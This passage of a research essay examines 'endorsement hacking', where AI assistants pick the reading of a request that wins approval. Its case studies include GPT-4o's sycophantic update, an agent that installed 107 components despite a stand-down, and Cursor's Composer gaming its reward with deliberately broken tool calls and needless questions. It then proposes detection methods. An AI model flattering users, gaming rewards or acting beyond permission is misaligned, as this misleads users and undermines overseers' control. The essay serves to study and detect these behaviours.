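The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended at a point inviting a disempowering reply, meaning one that takes over the user's judgement. For example, the user might ask what to do. They kept the 360 conversations in which a smaller Claude model, instructed to give disempowering replies, did so most often. For each of these, they sampled 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled the disempowering ones, and checked which replies the preference model scored highest. When the preference model had more replies to choose from, the share of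 disempowering replies among its picks changed little.

On average, the preference model seems to have given disempowering replies about the same reward as other replies. Its scores did not favour disempowering replies as users' ratings did, but training on those scores would not have removed the behaviour. The average may also hide differences between prompts, since the model sometimes scored the disempowering reply higher.

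Labelling the replies was difficult, and the grader sometimes gave different labels to two replies with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". Such a phrase can matter, but a model could also learn to add it to any advice. The prompts were artificial and chosen to provoke the behaviour, so the result describes how this preference model scores hard cases but doesn't measure how often they arise.

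### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case in which users' ratings entered the reward. The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data, including an extra reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in its early assessment OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

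Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small share of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model.

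The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting a problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just begun training the model to earn better ratings of that kind. A model that had learned to win undeserved approval would pass such a test more easily than one that hadn't.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. User feedback had contributed to the problem, but it also helped OpenAI discover it.

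OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with users who enjoy flattery and later regret it, but not with someone like Alice, whose long-term satisfaction is high.

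OpenAI described the failure as sycophancy, and it may have included both forms of endorsement hacking. A user who describes her plan to leave her job and asks "What do you think?" may want an assessment, or she may want encouragement to act on a decision she has already made. Training that rewarded encouragement could have led the model to treat every such message as a request for encouragement, which would be the first form. The second form would have occurred if the model talked a hesitant user into something rash, and she came to want it and thanked the model. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives figures on misread requests or changed wants, so whether either form occurred remains a guess.

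### An agent that took "continué" as permission

In an incident at the University of Cincinnati, a deployed system clearly chose a wrong reading, though nothing connects that choice to approval. In *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, Cuadros and Maiga (2026) describe a laboratory that used an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for its daily operations. The agent recommended installing a software tool. A second agent objected, the head of the laboratory decided against installing it, and the first agent acknowledged an instruction to stand down.

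Six hours later, the head of the laboratory forwarded the agent a social media thread about the same tool to discuss, and asked for any insights from the day. The agent presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. The reply was "continué", meant as "keep talking". The agent wrote "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and started without waiting for an answer. Within twelve minutes it had installed 107 components, overwritten the register of its existing skills and attempted a command that requires administrator rights, but it stopped when told to.

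The agent interpreted an ambiguous word in favour of what it had already recommended, which was installing the tool. It did not choose the reading that would win approval, since the head of the laboratory would have scored the installation very low and said so as soon as it came to light. Cuadros and Maiga point to more ordinary conditions, including unrestricted access to the computer, a stand-down that existed only as a message, and guidelines that told the agent both to ask first and to "be resourceful before asking". They mention training on preferences as one of several possible background influences but leave the question open. Their account covers a single incident, and one of them had built the system and took part in the events.

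### Training on live users

By March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, was training its coding model, Composer, directly on how users responded to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle in which the company collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model, checks it against standard tests and releases it, as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

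Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. Cursor discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits fell until the team noticed and changed the reward.

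The needless questions are better described as feedback gaming than as endorsement hacking, because their advantage came from a missing penalty and nothing suggests that programmers liked being asked. They do resemble the first form of endorsement hacking, in that the assistant treats a programmer's request for a code change as an invitation to discuss it, because discussion is safer. Training also doesn't always discourage clarifying questions, since Cursor's reward encouraged too many.

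Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done. They write that if the reward captures what users want, earning more of it makes a better model. That is true, but the condition is hard to meet. A programmer whose new payment module charges some customers twice will keep the code until customers complain, and until then it counts as a surviving edit. The team discovered the needless questions by monitoring how often the model edited code, not by asking whether users were satisfied.

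The company expects Composer to take on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours. Users would then give feedback less often, but they would be judging finished work. Their feedback would therefore be closer to a hindsight judgement, at least for faults that show up by the time they return.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports on about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against what Claude had told them and 9% when they didn't.

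Anthropic invented relationship scenarios based on the ways people push back. Claude wrote two responses to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's constitution. Users' thumbs-up ratings did not count towards the reward in this exercise. To test new models, Anthropic took conversations that users had shared through the ratings button, in which older models had been sycophantic, and had the new models continue them from partway through. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations. Anthropic cautions that it can't say how much the new training contributed, because much else had changed between the two models.

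Grading against written principles keeps a user's passing pleasure out of the reward, but it also excludes the user, the only person who knows what she meant. The sycophancy grader checks whether Claude is willing to push back, holds its position, praises in proportion and speaks frankly. An honest assistant that polished the founder's plan could pass every check. One of Anthropic's examples does involve interpretation. A user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Opus 4.7 answered that the messages were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. It used the rest of the conversation to find the worry behind the question, as the founder needed an assistant to do, though this is a single example chosen by the developer.

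Reducing flattery can also make a model too negative. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 and slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which discourage, dismiss or moralise. Such responses would serve a founder badly if she only wanted her typos fixed, but a measure of sycophancy alone would show an improvement.

OpenAI's evidence on its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, concerns a different kind of misreading. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that the model was substantially better at understanding what users intend. One of its tests gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards it has in normal use, and Astra never did. This failure is closer to the Cincinnati agent's than to the founder's problem, because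 it involves acting without the user's permission, whereas polishing a business plan is well within an assistant's authority.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers "verbalized metagaming", in which a model writes in its reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. An assistant writing that a user probably wanted criticism but would rate polish more highly would be unusually direct evidence of endorsement hacking. The absence of such statements would be much weaker evidence against it, since training can make a model more likely to choose the approved reading without the model ever writing down why.

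## How endorsement hacking could be detected

Suppose the founder adds "I've put my heart into this plan" to her request, and the assistant polishes the prose. Training may have taught it that proud authors approve of polished prose. But people who have put their heart into a plan often think it is finished and want only the wording tidied, so the assistant may have made a sensible guess. Her pride is evidence of both what would please her and what she means, so an assistant that ignored it would interpret her request less accurately.

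Studies of sycophancy face the same problem. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a prompt meant to induce sycophancy may contain valid evidence, so a model that changes its answer may be updating rationally. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models often accepted the claim when it came from the user, but far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert. They also followed a source more often when the prompt said it was more accurate. An unsupported claim did influence the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, but much of what looks like an effort to please may be the models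 relying too heavily on the information they are given.

The founder's approval doesn't show which of these explanations is correct, since she might like the polish in either case. A test needs other evidence of what she meant.

### Writing down the intended reading first

The simplest way to detect endorsement hacking is to have founders write down what they want done before they send a request. Each founder then makes her request in her own words, receives an answer and decides whether to give it a thumbs-up. Judges who see her recorded purpose, but not her rating, decide which reading the answer followed. Researchers can instead assign the purposes, telling half the participants to seek help finding weaknesses and half to seek help with polish.

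A positive result requires that the system's mistakes mostly go in one direction and that users approve of them. Suppose 100 founders want a critique and another 100 want polish. The system gives polish to 40 of those who wanted a critique, but a critique to only 8 of those who wanted polish. If 30 of the 40 press thumbs-up, their approval would reinforce the lean towards polish, though it wouldn't prove that approval had caused it.

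Recording a purpose first can also hide the problem, because a founder who has just written "find the holes" will probably word her request more clearly and check the answer more carefully. Researchers could estimate this effect by asking only half the founders to record a purpose and comparing the two groups' requests and ratings. Assigned purposes have a different weakness, because someone working on a stranger's plan takes no pride in it and may not be tempted by a polished version.

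Several benchmarks already use simulated users to fix the intended reading in advance. Dutta and colleagues did this with their lists of preferences, though they say they were not trying to imitate real users faithfully. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulated user has hidden intents and reveals one only when the assistant's question matches it. *π-Bench* (2026) tests personal assistants on longer work and tracks whether they infer each hidden intent or the user has to provide it. An intent counts as recoverable if the assistant could learn it from earlier sessions, files or a well-aimed question. This condition would help in testing for endorsement hacking because it excludes mistakes that no assistant could have avoided.

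Simulated users don't always follow their instructions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) audited a simulated user that was supposed to reveal one detail at a time. The simulated user almost never volunteered details on subjects the assistant hadn't raised, but 31% of its answers to one assistant and 20% of its answers to another revealed two or more hidden details.

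Simulated users' approval is even less reliable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people playing customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. They also rated the service more favourably. GPT-5.1's overall scores, for example, were too high by 18% of the rating scale. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could vary by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

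A simulator that approves too many wrong readings would lead researchers to overestimate endorsement hacking, while one as strict as that of Dutta and colleagues would lead them to miss it. Simulated users can help establish which reading an assistant chose, but researchers need real people to find out whether anyone approves of the wrong one.

### Changing only what would please the user

A more direct test sends each request in two versions that differ only in a cue about what would please the user. In an invented example, researchers write 200 requests like the founder's, all with the purpose of finding weaknesses. Each request contains some evidence of that purpose, such as a mention of hard questions at the last investor meeting. The assistant polishes 60 of the plans, or 30%. The researchers then add "I've put my heart into this plan" to every request, and the assistant polishes 96,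 or 48%.

The 18-point gap means 36 more founders would receive the wrong work. Nothing else in the requests changed, so the added sentence caused the difference. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the margin of error is about 9 points either way even if we treat the two sets of requests as unrelated. The added sentence can't explain the original 30%, which may come from misunderstanding or from a tendency to favour polish with or without the sentence.

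The gap alone doesn't show endorsement hacking, because the assistant may have treated the sentence as evidence of intent. The researchers assigned the purposes, so they know that it was misleading here, but the assistant could only go by what such sentences usually mean. Two further comparisons, again with invented numbers, help to separate reasonable inference from the rest:

| Who chooses the reading | Polish without the cue | Polish with the cue | Gap |
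|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 30% | 48% | 18 points |
| People paid to guess the purpose correctly | 30% | 36% | 6 points |
| The assistant, after the founder has said that she wants weaknesses found | 2% | 12% | 10 points |

The people in the second row gain nothing by pleasing the founder, so their 6-point shift is an estimate of how strong the sentence is as evidence. The assistant shifted 12 points more than they did. But these readers may be wrong about how founders write, and founders who had recorded their purposes would provide a better standard. If founders who mention their pride want polish 18 points more often, the assistant's response was reasonable.

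In the third row, the founder has already explained what she wants, so the assistant has hardly anything left to infer from her pride. If it still moves 10 points towards polish, interpretation alone does not explain the shift. However, a gap of zero in this row would not rule out endorsement hacking, because the assistant might follow explicit instructions and still favour the pleasing reading when a request is ambiguous.

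The assistant may respond excessively because it overreacts to any personal detail, not because it seeks approval. Researchers should therefore also try a cue that makes it more likely that she meant polish without suggesting that she would enjoy it, such as "The investors approved the numbers last week." Suppose this cue also moves the paid readers by 6 points. If it moves the assistant by 18, the assistant overreacts to cues in general. If it moves the assistant by 6, the other 12 points in the original test are specific to the pleasing cue.

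Researchers also need to strengthen the evidence of what the founder means while leaving the pleasing cue alone, and a good assistant should respond strongly to this change. Without this check, an assistant that ignored everything she said about herself would pass with a gap of zero. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found a similar pattern in factual questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, which makes Opus 5 look much less sycophantic. But when a credible source made the suggestion, which was right for half the questions, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

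Another version of the test keeps the request the same but changes who judges the work. Researchers could tell the assistant either that the founder will rate its work on Friday or that a checker with a record of her purpose will. The assistant then has the same evidence of what she meant, and only the way to win approval differs. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tried something similar with factual questions, telling models that either the user or only a private grader would see the answer. The user's false belief affected the models' answers about equally in both cases.

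That result counts against the idea that models adjust their agreement to the audience. It is weaker evidence about habits, since training on approval could make an answer more likely whoever reads it. The researchers also told the models in both conditions that only factual correctness would affect their score, which removed one reason to please the user. In the founder's case, a difference between the two judges would be strong evidence of endorsement hacking, but finding no difference would be weak evidence against it.

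Evaluation developers have started using such comparisons more widely. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a grader removes details that signal the user's stance, keeps the content of the task and compares the model's new answer with the original. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) compares answers to the same dilemma told in the first and third person, to see whether the model judges the person more gently when they are the one asking. Both methods test whether the model's judgement changes, but in the founder's case the change is in which task the model performs. Testing for a change in the model's reading of a request remains a proposal, and the hardest step would be finding cues that signal what the user would approve of but give no information about what they meant.

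### Measuring what users want, with a control group

Tests of the founder's original sentence can't detect whether an assistant changed what she wants. To detect that, researchers would have to ask a group of founders what they want, randomly give some of them an assistant, and ask everyone again on Sunday. The control group matters because founders may change their minds over a weekend anyway, after sleeping on it or talking to a friend.

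The test is positive if the assistant's users shift towards the work it had already done more than the control group does. Good advice could also cause this, so the researchers should then tell users what evidence the assistant had for its claims and ask them again. If many return to their original wishes after learning that its remark about investors had no basis, their approval was not a reflective endorsement. The comparison resembles the counterfactual approval that Armstrong and colleagues' remedy requires, but the last step keeps good evidence from counting against the assistant.

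The closest experiment had reassuring results. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one, or neither. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Yet on average it moved people away from their leanings, bringing the choices of people with opposing leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the opposite.

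Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect, but people's choices were still no further apart than in the control group. Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, which qualifies the finding by Cheng and colleagues that people prefer affirming replies to critical ones. The Cheng experiment had no group without an assistant, so it couldn't show how using an ordinary chatbot compares with deciding alone.

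However, Conlon and Schwardmann's measure could miss the change that matters for the founder. It compares people who lean one way with people who lean the other, so if an assistant moved both groups equally towards polish, the distance between them would stay the same. A test for endorsement hacking would have to measure movement towards whatever the assistant had supplied. The experiment also recorded choices, which can change when people learn new facts even if they still want the same thing.

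The choice of control group can make a large difference. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and researchers then assigned them a partner at random. After five minutes of conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

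Most of this gap came from people who moved away from AI after talking to a human. Among everyone who talked to a person, the share choosing AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. The group sizes imply that about 68% of the people who talked to an AI had chosen one in the first place, so their overall preference hardly changed. The researchers also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which preferences shifted towards AI when the conversations were personal. Everyone in that study talked to ChatGPT, so it had no group without an assistant either.

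A founder with no settled purpose may also invent one to answer the questionnaire and then stick to it, which would make the assistant seem less influential than it is. Some founders should therefore answer only the final questions. A later follow-up would help show whether a change lasts. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), a study of goals written by AI, contacted participants again after two weeks. Participants first wrote down what they remembered of their goals, then saw the originals and rated how committed they felt to them. Following the same order with the founder would show whether she had forgotten her purpose or remembered it and changed her mind.

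Growing confidence is weak evidence that a change was for the better. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a user who reasons perfectly but assumes that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample. If the chatbot picks examples that fit what she already believes, she becomes more confident with each one without learning anything new. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, participants became more confident after talking to the ordinary chatbot, but they also became more accurate on tasks with right answers, which is better evidence that it had informed them.

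### Scoring equally good answers to different readings

Developers can also test whether the reward model favours the answers users are likely to approve of. They could write a good polished plan and a good list of weaknesses, then see which one the model scores higher as a response to the founder's sentence. Hahm and colleagues used this method to show that their reward model favoured the word "AI" in otherwise similar answers.

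Most people who write the sentence may want polish, so a higher score for polish doesn't by itself show endorsement hacking. Developers should therefore score the same two answers again with her purpose stated. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the polished plan scores 1.5 points higher when she asks for polish, but the list of weaknesses scores only 0.1 higher when she asks for weaknesses. An unbiased reward model would score the right answer higher by the same margin in both cases, here 0.8. This one adds 0.7 to the polished plan's relative score whichever she asks for. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer with a 0.7 advantage would win about two in three comparisons against an otherwise equal answer.

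The extra 0.7 may only mean that the polished plan was better work. To match the two answers, developers could plant ten language errors and ten errors of business reasoning in the original plan, then use an edit that fixes eight of the language errors and a critique that finds eight of the reasoning errors. They should also match the answers for length, because reward models often favour longer answers. Finding a flaw in a forecast is still harder than fixing a comma, so matching the counts does not make the two answers equivalent. The result is more convincing if the advantage persists across many plans and several ways of matching.

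*RMGAP* (2026) uses a similar idea to test reward models on style. For each of four answers in different styles, a model writes a prompt that makes that answer the best fit without naming its style. Developers could adapt the method by using answers based on different readings of a request instead of answers in different styles.

A reward model that favours polish is a reason to expect endorsement hacking, but the effect also depends on how the assistant is trained, so confirming it would require checking the assistant's own behaviour.

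### Signs inside the model

Another approach is to look for evidence in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, by Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, compares three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the activations of examples that showed it and subtracted the average of examples that didn't. The result is a direction, and the further an answer's activations lie along it, the stronger the evidence of that behaviour.

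In the middle layers of Qwen3-30B, these directions distinguished false agreement from true agreement almost perfectly, even though the model repeated the user's answer in both cases. Adding the false-agreement direction to the activations changed the rate of false agreement by 17 percentage points on average, and the rates of the other behaviours by about one point. Similar separations appeared in other models, though the effects were smaller on harder questions.

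This is encouraging for detecting endorsement hacking, where identical polished plans can have different causes. But the two kinds of agreement also differed in whether the claim was true, so a detector could have separated them by recognising false statements rather than the user's influence. The researchers say the relation to honesty and deception remains open. A detector of false statements would miss the founder's polished plan if the plan contained none.

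A detector for one kind of sycophancy may not work for another. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained detectors on cases where a model gave in to a factual error, then tested them on cases where it gave up a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. On a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect), the score fell only from 0.98 to 0.91 in Gemma 3, but from 0.91 to 0.61 in Llama 3.1.

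Shapira, Cheng and Orgad identified 1,000 of the billions of weights in each of two small models that supported agreement with users' false beliefs, and set them to zero. Sycophancy declined and general abilities survived, but the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers selected weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. This is compatible with the separation reported in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, because that paper's cases of true agreement involved answers the model already knew and so required no correction. But it suggests that switching off a model's response to pleasing cues could also damage its ability to learn what the user means.

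A detector for endorsement hacking would need examples such as pairs of polished business plans, one written for a founder who wanted polish and the other for a founder whose pride led the assistant away from her stated purpose. Researchers could collect such pairs from the cue test. They would then have to try the detector on requests unrelated to business plans, to check that it hadn't just learned to recognise proud founders.

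### Benchmarks, explanations and later reports

Developers already have sources of evidence that take less work. General benchmarks are the most convenient, but they missed much of the manipulation that Williams and colleagues had trained into their assistants. When sycophancy is measured with a single score, a model can also score well by being stubborn, as the comparison between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 shows.

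Another option is to ask the assistant why it chose polish. Its explanation may be wrong, and researchers can check it only by changing the supposed cause. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) does this by giving models a suggested answer and asking them to end each response with a statement of what they relied on. It compares these statements with four answers to the same question without the suggestion. Frontier models nearly always gave the statement in the required form, so formatting errors don't explain their low scores. Some answers mentioned the suggestion, as in "Norway (which you mentioned)", without saying that it had determined the answer. An assistant could similarly mention the founder's pride without revealing that it had changed the task because of it.

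The founder's report on Sunday is useful if she has noticed a problem. If she hasn't, she may defend work she didn't ask for, as some participants did after undetected swaps. Satisfaction with the conversation is an even weaker guide. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of people chose a sponsored book after talking to a chatbot that promoted it, compared with about 22% of those using an ordinary search page. Chatbot users were more satisfied with the experience than search users, but no more confident that the book suited them.

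### Combining the tests

None of the studies described here combined a known intended reading, two readings that differ in appeal, and approval from real people. Researchers have used parts of this design for other purposes, mostly to study clarifying questions, false beliefs or decisions.

A combined study could trace endorsement hacking from the assistant's answers back to its training. Founders would record their purposes, and researchers would vary the pleasing cues in their requests. If the assistant favoured polish more than the evidence justified, developers could check whether the reward model did too, and whether the preference predated approval training. Clustering answers, as Hahm and colleagues do, might help them find other requests whose answers divide in the same way.

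The most informative test would be to train two copies of the same starting model, one on ordinary thumbs-up ratings and the other on ratings from judges who compare each answer with the founder's recorded purpose. If only the first copy shifted towards polishing when founders said they were proud of their work, the difference in feedback would be the likely cause. Developers could then train a third copy by rewarding severe critiques, whatever the founder had wanted. If endorsement hacking is at work, this copy should lean towards critiques, even for founders who only wanted their typos fixed.

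Outside researchers can test any public assistant with recorded purposes and altered cues. They can also try the training comparison on small open models, but only the developers of the most widely used assistants have the starting models and reward models needed to run it on those assistants.
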